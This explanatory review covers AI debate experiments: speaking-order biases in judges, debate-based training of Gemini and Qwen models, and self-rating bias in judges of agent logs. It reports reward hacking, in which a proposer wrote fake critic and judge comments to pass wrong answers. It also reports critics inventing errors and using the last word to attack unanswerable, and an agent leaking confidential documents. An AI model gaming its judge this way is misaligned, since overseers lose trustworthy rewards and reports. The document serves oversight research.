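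## Debate experiments that vary who speaks first and last

Changing who speaks last usually means holding a new debate, in which the last speaker may also get an extra chance to reply.

### How many replies each side gets

Suppose Debater A and Debater B each write one turn per round for three rounds. The table shows the latest opposing turn that each debater can read before writing each turn.

| Turn | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
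|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | none | none |
| B, round 1 | none | A's round 1 |
| A, round 2 | B's round 1 | B's round 1 |
| B, round 2 | A's round 1 | A's round 2 |
| A, round 3 | B's round 2 | B's round 2 |
| B, round 3 | A's round 2 | A's round 3 |

In the simultaneous debate, each side gets two replies, and neither can answer the other's final turn. In the sequential debate, A gets two replies and B gets three, and only B's final turn goes unanswered. With n rounds, each side gets n − 1 replies in a simultaneous debate, while in a sequential one A gets n − 1 and B gets n. In a one-round sequential debate, only B replies. Over ten rounds, A replies nine times and B ten, but B still speaks last.

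Sequential turns aren't clearly worse than simultaneous ones at helping a judge find the truth, because the second speaker, B, can reply to everything A writes. B can then catch a lie in A's final turn, which would go unanswered in a simultaneous debate. A lie in B's final turn goes unanswered in both formats.

When debaters take turns, the debater who speaks last gets an extra reply, and the judge also reads that debater's words last. In a simultaneous debate, neither side gets an extra reply, so reversing the printed order measures the effect of reading order alone.

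### An advantage for the second debater

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on questions without right answers. Most were short moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. The researchers began with 300 questions and asked four models for their views on each one several times, in different words. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, leaving 145.

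GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair. "Debater 2" is whichever model spoke second. The stronger model was Debater 2 in exactly half the debates, so Debater 2 should win about 145 if order makes no difference. A fair coin tossed 290 times would give 163 or more heads only about 2% of the time.

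In five of the six pairings, Debater 2 won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where Debater 2's win rate was still above 50%, according to the paper's appendix. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge had a systematic bias toward the second debater.

The exception was also a very uneven match, as o3 won 76% of its sequential debates with Gemini. Order matters less when one side is much stronger, but this explains only a little of the exception. In the logistic model used earlier for answer order, an effect that gives Debater 2 a 60% share of the wins when the debaters are equal would still give it about 57% in a match this uneven.

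Giving each model one chance to speak first kept the ranking of the debaters fairly stable. The researchers rated them on an Elo scale, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Debater | Elo, sequential | Elo, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 108 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −54 | −88 |
| GPT-4o | −60 | −35 |

Only the two lowest-ranked models changed places between the two formats. A developer looking for the model that argues best may therefore get a similar answer from either format, if each model speaks first equally often.

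### Was it the order or the position?

In the simultaneous debates, the researchers could print each round's arguments in both orders and average the verdicts. They couldn't do this in the sequential debates, where Debater 2 answers what Debater 1 has just written, so they swapped which model opened. This balances speaking order across the models but not across the positions they argued for.

The opening model chose its position, and Debater 2 had to take the other one. Before the opener chose, the researchers described to it a judge whose outlook clashed with its own view. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. Openers often gave up their own view to suit the judge described to them. The real judge had no such outlook, because the researchers had told it to be objective.

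If both models in a pair chose the same position, that position went first in both debates and Debater 2 argued the opposite one. Debater 2's position would often have been the one the models themselves believed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku could easily have believed it too.

The judge certainly had preferences. On an average question, 86% of its verdicts in sequential debates went to the same position, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Suppose that a judge ignores order completely and gives its preferred position 86% of the wins. The number of wins for Debater 2 then depends only on how often Debater 2 happens to argue for that position:

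| Share of debates in which Debater 2 has the judge's preferred position | Expected wins for Debater 2, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 145 |
| 60% | 166 |
| 70% | 187 |

The last two rows would look like a bias toward the second speaker, though this judge has none. Some of the measured advantage, and conceivably all of it, could therefore come from the choice of which position to argue. This is more plausible because debaters in the same study were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so an opener who abandoned its own view to please the imaginary judge was probably at a disadvantage.

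The existing debates could help settle this. When the two models chose opposite positions, each kept its position in both debates and only the order changed, so counting Debater 2's wins on those questions alone would remove the problem.

Comparing the results with a fair coin also somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. If Debater 2 argues for the same position in both debates on a question, the two verdicts will tend to agree, so 290 debates provide less information than 290 coin tosses. In the worst case, the number of wins would vary by chance about 1.4 times as much as the comparison assumes. The six pairings also share one judge and one set of questions, so their results aren't independent.

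Even if Debater 2 has a real advantage, it could come from better rebuttals rather than judge bias. When a question has a known answer, researchers can at least check whether speaking last helps the true side more than the false one, but they can't do that with a moral dilemma.

The simultaneous debates offer another way to separate the two explanations. The same judge read each debate in both printed orders, so the share of verdicts for the side printed second would show how much reading order alone matters. Any larger advantage in sequential debates would have to come from the new turns, including the extra reply. The researchers averaged over the two orders, which was the right way to rate the debaters but cancels out the effect of reading order.

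### Why accuracy can miss a last-word advantage

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats, using models that are now well out of date, and found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions with known answers, drawn from nine question sets. The judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In the sequential debates, Alice went first in each round and Bob had the last word. The researchers concluded that the potential asymmetry between Alice and Bob is unimportant.

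This result and the later one can both be true, because one study counted how often the right answer won and the other counted how often the second speaker won. As with answer order, an advantage for Bob barely changes average accuracy when he has the right answer half the time.

Average accuracy can hide a last-word advantage. In an example with invented numbers, a judge is right 70.1% of the time in simultaneous debates. Adding a moderate last-word advantage to the same logistic model makes the judge right 77.7% of the time when the true side speaks last and 61.1% when it speaks first. The second speaker now wins 58% of the debates, but the judge's average accuracy only falls to 69.4%. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each set, far too few to detect such a small change in accuracy.

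The same judge could therefore have produced both results. Bob may or may not have had an advantage in the 2024 debates, but average accuracy was a poor way to look for one. His share of the wins would be a better measure, and easier to interpret than the later study's figures, because the researchers assigned the answers in 2024 and neither debater could choose the easier side.

The advantage from an extra reply may have been small with these judges. Cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference to accuracy. In the study's default format, simultaneous debate, a single round contains no replies, so the judges apparently gained little from them. The researchers also read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument,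 but the judge didn't use that information. A judge that overlooks good rebuttals won't give much extra credit to the side that gets one more, though it might still favor whatever it read last.

### When random order is enough

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found position bias in their judges. They averaged the number of the answer each judge chose, 1 or 2, so 1.5 would mean no preference. The averages often differed from 1.5, more so in debates than in consultancy or when the judge answered the question alone.

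One possible reason is that a debate gives the judge more cues that favor the same answer. The study's debate prompt assigns answer 1 to the first debater it names and answer 2 to the second, and Alice's turns always appear above Bob's. A judge that prefers the number 1, the name Alice or the argument it reads first would choose the same answer. Without a debate, the only cues of this kind are the order and numbering of the answers.

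Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored answers based on whether they came first or second, so they recommended judging every question in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found no significant difference in average accuracy, though the results varied a little less. They concluded that randomizing the order of the answers is enough.

The two recommendations start from different baselines. Khan and colleagues told Kenton and colleagues privately that they always put the correct answer first when they judged each question only once. A preference for the first answer would raise a judge's measured accuracy in that setup unless a second reading corrected it. Kenton and colleagues had already randomized the position of the correct answer, so a second reading had little bias left to correct.

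Randomizing the speaking order keeps judges' preference for a speaking position from biasing an average over many debates, but the preference can still affect a single verdict. It was just as strong when the researchers used both orders. This matters if each verdict decides which debater receives a reward.

### People seem to favor the first speaker

In contrast, the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues at Brown University suggests that speaking first is an advantage, at least with human judges. Each of 369 people read one debate in which one side accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that side spoke second. In the debates without added rhetorical tricks, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75% and 32%.

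There were only four stories. The true side spoke first in two and second in the other two, which the researchers say makes this comparison free of confounding. But the order within each story never changed, so the comparison is also between two pairs of stories. For each story, the table gives the accuracy of the people who explained their verdicts, across all versions, and the number of AI judges that were right about the version without tricks.

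| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | People who were right | AI judges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The last two stories have the same speaking order, yet people's accuracy differed by 22 percentage points between them, as much as the supposed effect of order. If order had no effect and some stories were easier than others, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the two easiest stories. The researchers calculated their p-value (below 0.001) as if the 369 people were independent evidence about order, but everyone who read a given story saw it in the same order.

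In the necklace story, the thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet. Of the people who based their verdict on physical evidence like this, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. A clue that is easy to notice could make a story easy to judge correctly in either speaking order.

Liu and colleagues also report that people chose the side with the rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The researchers gave the trick to each side about equally often, so this gap reflects the same general preference for the first side and isn't separate evidence of an order effect. That preference might come from the suspects the first side happened to accuse.

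If people did favor the first speaker, an extra chance to reply was not the reason. Although the debates look sequential, the second speaker had no more to answer than the first. Both sides had instructions not to rebut anything in their argument turns. In the rebuttals, each side replied to the planned content of the other's accusation, not to the wording of the latest turn. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing the effect of reading order than the value of speaking last.

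This also means the researchers could probably have run a proper swap test. If they had exchanged the two openings, the two arguments and the two rebuttals, the debate would still have made sense with almost every sentence unchanged. For each story, showing one order to half of the readers and the other order to the rest would then have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

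### The AI judges on the same stories

The researchers used six AI judges to select their manipulated debates, so those debates are a poor test of how AI judges behave. They didn't select the four original debates this way. In those four, the judges were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the opposite of the pattern for human judges.

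The AI judges chose the last speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts (63%), while people chose the first speaker 71% of the time on the same texts. If each AI verdict were a coin flip, the last speaker would be chosen 15 or more times about 15% of the time, so the AI result on its own is weak evidence of a preference for the last speaker. Among the individual models, GPT-4.1 Mini chose the last speaker in all four stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only one, and GPT-5.4 identified the culprit every time.

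The comparison with people is a little more informative, because both groups read the same debates. The stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were easier for people but not for the AI judges. The two groups must therefore differ either in how they respond to order or in which clues they find convincing, but four stories aren't enough to tell which.

The human result is some evidence against using people's verdicts to predict an AI judge's order bias, or the reverse. In an earlier experiment, AI judges of website debates also favored the side that spoke last, but other AI judges have favored the first of two listed answers, so AI judges don't consistently favor whatever comes last.

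### Avoiding the problem with simultaneous turns

The same team had found an advantage for the second debater, so it used simultaneous turns in its next study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, in three turns of at most 100 words. One statement in each pair was true. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The researchers also swapped the order of the arguments within each round, giving 200 debates.

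Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. The AI judges in this table received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
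| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Since the order was balanced, a fixed preference for the first or last argument is unlikely to explain why people's verdicts improved.

Although the title describes who improved, people were still far less accurate after the debate than the larger AI judges had been before it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had less to gain because their training had already covered many of the facts. They note that *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found AI judges more accurate than people.

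The human gain in the first row is also less certain than it looks. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant. The group with the largest gain had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean.

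To compare AI judges with people from a similar starting point, the researchers told the AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Reading the debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4's slipped from 52.3% to 50.8%. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o were within the range of those for the three human groups. The test is weakened by the fact that a judge that keeps a false belief may simply be following its instructions. Still, the results make it hard to defend a sharp division between people and AI judges.

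The study also had to account for order among the judges, since some of them discussed the debate in panels of three or seven. The judges wrote each round simultaneously but then read one another's arguments as a list. The researchers printed the first round in the order 1, 2, 3 and the second in the order 3, 2, 1, so that every judge had the same average position. Judge 1 still came last in the second round, so the researchers also randomized which judges held the true belief and which the false one.

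A sequential debate could use a similar pattern, with A opening the first round and B the second. Over two rounds, each side would get one chance to answer a new argument, but A would have the last word. Reversing the order in half of the debates would balance that advantage across the set, though not within any one debate.

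## Training experiments with a fixed proposer and critic

When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, its biases affect both debaters equally if they regularly swap roles. In two training studies from 2026, the debaters can't swap, because one always proposes an answer and the other always criticizes it.

### Why a bias toward one role doesn't cancel out

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a debate between two interchangeable debaters. Both state an answer at the same time and then take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact it hears but hears only a limited number. Even with this ideal judge, a debater never does worse by speaking second than by speaking first.

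Suppose two debaters each reveal one fact. One wants the judge's final estimate to be high, and the other wants it to be low. Whichever fact comes first, the second speaker can choose a fact that moves the estimate to 0.3 or one that moves it to 0.7. The debater who wants a high estimate therefore gets 0.7 by speaking second but only 0.3 by speaking first.

Kovařík and Carey therefore choose the first speaker at random and treat the debaters equally in every other way. Swapping the two answers then exactly reverses the expected rewards, so neither debater benefits from its speaking position. This makes the game fair but not necessarily accurate, since any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 in the example would be an equally good move.

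A proposer and a critic can't swap speaking order like this, because the proposer has to open and, in a two-turn debate, the critic always has the last word. In both training studies, a single model is the proposer in some debates and the critic in others. That balances the model's total reward, but every proposal still faces the same disadvantage. Developers care about the proposals because a deployed model would usually give its answer without any debate.

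### How a lean toward the critic affects learning

An example with invented numbers shows how a judge's lean toward the critic affects training. Suppose the proposer wins with probability σ(q − b), where σ is the logistic function, q is the strength of the case for the answer and b is the judge's lean toward the critic. Correct answers have q = 1 and wrong ones have q = −1.

| | No lean (b = 0) | Lean toward the critic (b = 2) |
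|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct answer | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gap | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The judge's bias lowers the rewards for both correct and incorrect answers, and it halves the gap between them. An equal reduction would do little harm, but a smaller gap weakens the training signal that leads the model to prefer correct answers.

Many training methods have the model answer the same question several times and subtract the average reward from each reward. This offsets the general drop in rewards but leaves the gap between correct and wrong answers at 0.22. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If half the answers are correct and each reward equals the exact chance of winning, this restores the gap completely, because correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1 with or without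 the judge's lean.

Real rewards come from a limited number of verdicts, so they contain random noise, and the division magnifies that noise too. The lean still shrinks the normalized gap by about a third when each answer gets one verdict, and by about a fifth when the reward is the average of eight.

Normalizing can't help when every answer to a question gets the same reward. If a group has eight answers, four of them correct, and each gets one verdict, the biased judge rejects all eight 24% of the time. The unbiased judge gives all eight the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

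A judge's lean toward the critic can also help. Suppose the proposer has become so persuasive that correct answers earn 0.95 and wrong ones 0.73 (q = 3 and q = 1). A lean of 2 toward the critic lowers these rewards to 0.73 and 0.27, which roughly doubles the gap between them. A critic might therefore improve training partly by offsetting the judge's tendency to believe the proposer.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

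In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not update during training. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise its successor.

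| Format | What the judge reads | Who speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice's solution | Alice |
| AB | Alice's solution and Bob's critique | Bob |
| ABA | Alice's solution, Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal | Alice |

Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts. Each reasons privately before writing a reply for the others to see. The judge then decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice wins six of the eight verdicts, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

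The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison where they rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, without a judge. This comparison gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

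TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. It is 78% accurate and has an MCC of 0.44. If it later accepts all 70 correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 73%, but its MCC falls to 0.27.

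In format A, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily dropped, and Alice's accuracy eventually fell too. In format AB, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, format A | 72.6% |
| Judge, format AB | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, based on three runs of format A, four of AB and one with correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

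Finding each run's peak also required the correct answers. A developer who relies on an AI judge usually doesn't have those answers and can't tell when to stop training, so the fact that accuracy stayed high matters more than its slightly higher peak.

Slower learning might explain part of the stability. To keep the two players stable, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate in debates and only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. This would delay reward hacking as well as progress. But when they matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training. Accuracy leveled off around then and held, which slow learning alone doesn't easily explain. Running format A at the lower learning rate would test this more directly.

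### Borrowed voices and word limits

In format A, Alice learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by Bob or the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one example, Alice gave a wrong answer to a counting problem and added comments in which "Bob" found no flaws and "the judge" called the reasoning easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the answer.

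Bob takes no part in format A, but the judge's prompt still mentions him as the side that wins if Alice is wrong. An invented concession from Bob could therefore look to the judge like an opponent's admission. Alice also learned to sound authoritative, take unproved shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

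Because these habits developed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the comments in borrowed voices contributed. Deleting only those comments and judging the solutions again would measure their effect. In format AB, where a real critique follows the solution, Alice's solutions from late in training no longer contained such tricks, although some still relied on shortcuts.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate because the judge favored longer text. This would correspond to a very large b in the illustration above. With b = 6, Alice would earn less than 0.01 for both correct and wrong answers, so she would have almost nothing to learn from.

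The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced a player's reward for exceeding the limit. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The limit also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

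Bob developed the same habits whether the prompt made him an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions or asked him for the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training he often conceded. Later he rarely did, and he objected to ambiguities in the wording of problems when he had no better objection. Conceding lowers Bob's reward whenever it persuades the judge that Alice is right.

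A critic whose reward depended on the truth would avoid this conflict, and the researchers tried that separately, with a frozen Alice. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when his reward depended only on his own assessment, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This approach also requires correct answers, which developers lack for the tasks where they most need a judge.

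### Does the extra turn help, or the last word?

Comparing AB with ABA seems to test the effect of speaking last, because Bob speaks last in AB and Alice speaks last in ABA. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA showed no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, MCC was most stable under ABA, then AB, then A, and accuracy followed the same order. ABA with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as AB with the standard one.

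But moving from AB to ABA changes at least three things:

- The judge reads an additional turn, in which Alice can correct a false accusation.
- The last speaker is now the proposer instead of the critic.
- The judge's prompt is different. Only the ABA version tells the judge to ignore who spoke last, and it adds a warning that Alice will defend even a wrong answer.

None of the reported experiments tests these changes separately. The standard judge showed no difference, which suggests that having the last word mattered little there, but the new instruction could have canceled out an effect. With the weakened judge, Bob often won in AB by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem. A rebuttal could expose such claims, so ABA might have helped even if the judge had no preference for the last speaker.

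*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without training. The researchers generated up to 20 proposals for each of 10 coding questions and kept the one the judge rated highest. With no critic, this selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique prevented the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal again changed both the number of turns and the last speaker. The experiment also used very few questions.

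A better test would use the same instructions in AB and ABA and add a third format, ABAB. If ABA's advantage comes from having more turns, ABAB should do at least as well as ABA. If it comes from the proposer speaking last, ABAB should lose some of that advantage.

### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a model in a four-turn format in which the critic speaks last. They also used a two-turn format like AB. Their debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The debates covered the harder questions in a standard mathematics collection.

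With that judge, both debate formats improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic, but less than training on correct answers. In the four-turn format, however, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct proposals. The critic had learned to call every proposal incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, declined in the same way, but more slowly.

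The critic also learned to use the turn order. It would call the proposal correct in its first critique, leaving the proposer nothing to rebut, and then call it incorrect in the final turn. This is clearer evidence than a high win rate that the critic exploited having the last word, because it saved its attack for the one turn the proposer couldn't answer. Wells and colleagues attribute the misleading critiques both to the last word and to a reward that always favors attacking. Since the critic had both incentives throughout, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

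The proposer still improved even though the judge was likely to reject its answer, which fits the illustration. The researchers generated eight debates per question and subtracted each role's average reward from its rewards, so a generally harsh judge didn't by itself penalize proposing. The proposer could learn as long as better proposals won somewhat more often than worse ones. Google DeepMind found something similar when it told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

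The critic also speaks last in format AB, where Google DeepMind's standard judge remained reliable, so a closing critic doesn't always make the judge unreliable. That judge was more capable than the one in the other study, and Bob had a strict word limit. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model in the other study could already solve most of its problems at the start of training. Persuasion may then have been the easiest way to earn more reward. Wells and colleagues describe one set of runs with a single random seed and call their results preliminary.

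They suggest changing the rules, either by penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or by having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. With simultaneous statements, the proposer would also get a final turn that the critic couldn't answer. But a critic that had falsely conceded could still attack in its own final statement without facing a reply, and it would still be rewarded only if the proposal was rejected.

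### When the critic may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a critic without this incentive. Their critic chooses whether to agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose. They asked whether adding a critic would improve a weaker judge's verdicts for use as rewards, but they didn't train the models on those verdicts.

Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. Compared with a proposer arguing alone, it raised macro-F1 by about 14 points for a Qwen pairing on coding problems, and by 14 and 16 points for Gemini and Claude Opus pairings on visual logic puzzles. In these three pairings, the judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers at roughly the same rate.

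This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the runs by Wells and colleagues, where the trained critic made the judge reject correct answers. The balance between the two errors matters for training because endorsing wrong answers teaches the model that flawed reasoning works, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. Rejections also become serious once they are so frequent that correct answers earn hardly more than wrong ones.

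The other two pairings showed no significant benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they present it as a hypothesis that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify.

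Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the speeches after the initial answer were simultaneous, so the benefit came mainly from a second opinion on the answer and not from speaking last. A developer could get most of that benefit from one independent critique. The benefit might not survive training, because a critic rewarded for agreeing or disagreeing might learn to say whatever the judge tends to believe.

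### Errors that don't average out

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) outline what developers would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. They expect training to tolerate many random mistakes by the judge, because these should average out over many debates. They worry only about systematic errors, such as a tendency to believe claims that appeal to emotion. Their argument requires that human verdicts have limited systematic error and that an AI judge imitating those verdicts adds little more of it. They don't know how low the error would have to be.

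Under the logistic function, an honest debater with an advantage of q = 1 wins 73% of debates. If a random fault reverses one verdict in five, the honest debater wins 64%, so training still favors honesty but progresses more slowly. If the judge instead gives 1.5 units to a rhetorical trick that only the dishonest debater uses, the honest debater wins 38%, and further training strengthens the dishonest strategy.

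People also make systematic errors of this kind. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, tricks such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies shifted human verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The models were told to use these tricks, so the result doesn't show how readily a model would learn them in training.

The danger grows when debaters can choose what the judge examines. In a recursive debate, they break a claim into smaller claims and follow one disputed branch until they reach something the judge can check. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such debates as trees whose branches end in questions for people to answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 of these questions and the judge has a one-in-1,000 chance of being systematically wrong about each, independently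 of the others. Checking a question at random would almost always give a correct verdict. But there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one question in the tree, and a dishonest debater who can find it and steer the debate there will win.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this problem "judge hacking" in a theoretical paper from June 2026, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes juries of diverse judges to reduce the risk. In the example above, a majority of three judges with unrelated errors would be wrong about three questions in a million. The chance that the tree contains a misjudged question would fall from 63% to 0.3%.

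As with order effects, combining judges doesn't correct a bias they share. Suppose three judges all lean toward the critic by 2 units, as in the earlier illustration, and their random errors are independent. A correct answer persuades one judge 27% of the time but wins a majority only 18% of the time. The gap between the acceptance rates of correct and wrong answers shrinks from 0.22 to 0.17. Averaging the three votes would keep the gap at 0.22 and reduce the noise, but the lean would remain. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and none significantly improved the group's accuracy.

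## Studies of judges that read agent transcripts

Unlike the judges in those training runs, which took no part in the debates, a model that judges an agent's log is often judging its own actions, because developers ask models to check their own work. In that case, the assistant tag matters more than any name because it marks the actions that look like the judge's own.

### How a log reaches the judge

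A transcript of an agent sorting a company's email might begin with a system message that describes the job and a user message that asks the agent to clear the inbox. In the first assistant message, the agent calls a tool that opens an email. The tool's output arrives in a separate message, the agent makes another call, and the pattern repeats. At some point, the agent forwards a confidential contract to a stranger.

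A developer who wants a model to rate that action can add a question to the end of the same conversation, so that the model sees the action in an earlier assistant message. The developer can also paste the log into a user message in a new conversation. The words "user" and "assistant" may still appear in the log, but only as text. If the log is very long, the judge may get a summary instead, and its rating then depends on what another model left out.

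OpenAI combines the model-based reviewer that checks its internal agents with probes of their internal activity and an investigative agent.

### The same action in three places

Khullar and colleagues compared a model's ratings of the same action when it appeared in three different places. In the baseline, the action appears in a user message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, it appears in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

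The main experiments covered four settings:

| Setting | Action to rate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a real software issue, which the researchers also checked by running the project's tests | The judge, or another model for comparison |
| Code risk | A patch with a security flaw that a comment planted in the code had asked for | The judge, or another model for comparison |
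| Confidential email | An email agent's disclosure of company documents under pressure | The judge |
| Computer use | Responses to 200 situations such as phishing emails, malware pop-ups and genuine system notices | Fixed examples |

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All ten showed the bias in at least one setting, though not in every setting.

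For code correctness, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5.

GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Given one good patch and one bad one, it would therefore rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and 11 times in 100 in a single reply.

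The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. Adding a point to every rating wouldn't have changed it, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. A ceiling effect could explain part of the difference, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one more point, but the ratings become less useful either way.

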